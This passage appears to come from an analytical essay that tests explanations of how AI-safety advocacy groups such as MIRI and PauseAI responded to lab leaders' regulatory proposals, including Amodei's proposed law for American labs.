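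These responses don't fully test the prediction about the race, because no lab leader proposed a binding halt for every country. Amodei's proposed law would bind only American labs at first, and he left global action to diplomacy. The groups' response would be much more informative if he proposed a treaty with inspections and enforceable limits on training. If they rejected it, their reasons would show whether they distrusted the lab that proposed it or objected to limits that still allowed superintelligence.

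The position explanation also predicts too little of what happened. MIRI helped when lab employees asked for new tools, but it kept asking supporters to press politicians for a halt. This is only weak evidence against it, since an essay or open letter gives outsiders no power over a lab's decisions, and Anthropic's promised conversations would give them access but no leverage. The events of September did make journalists and politicians suddenly want to hear about AI, and PauseAI rushed to reach them. That fits the milder version of the explanation, that groups go wherever people will listen.
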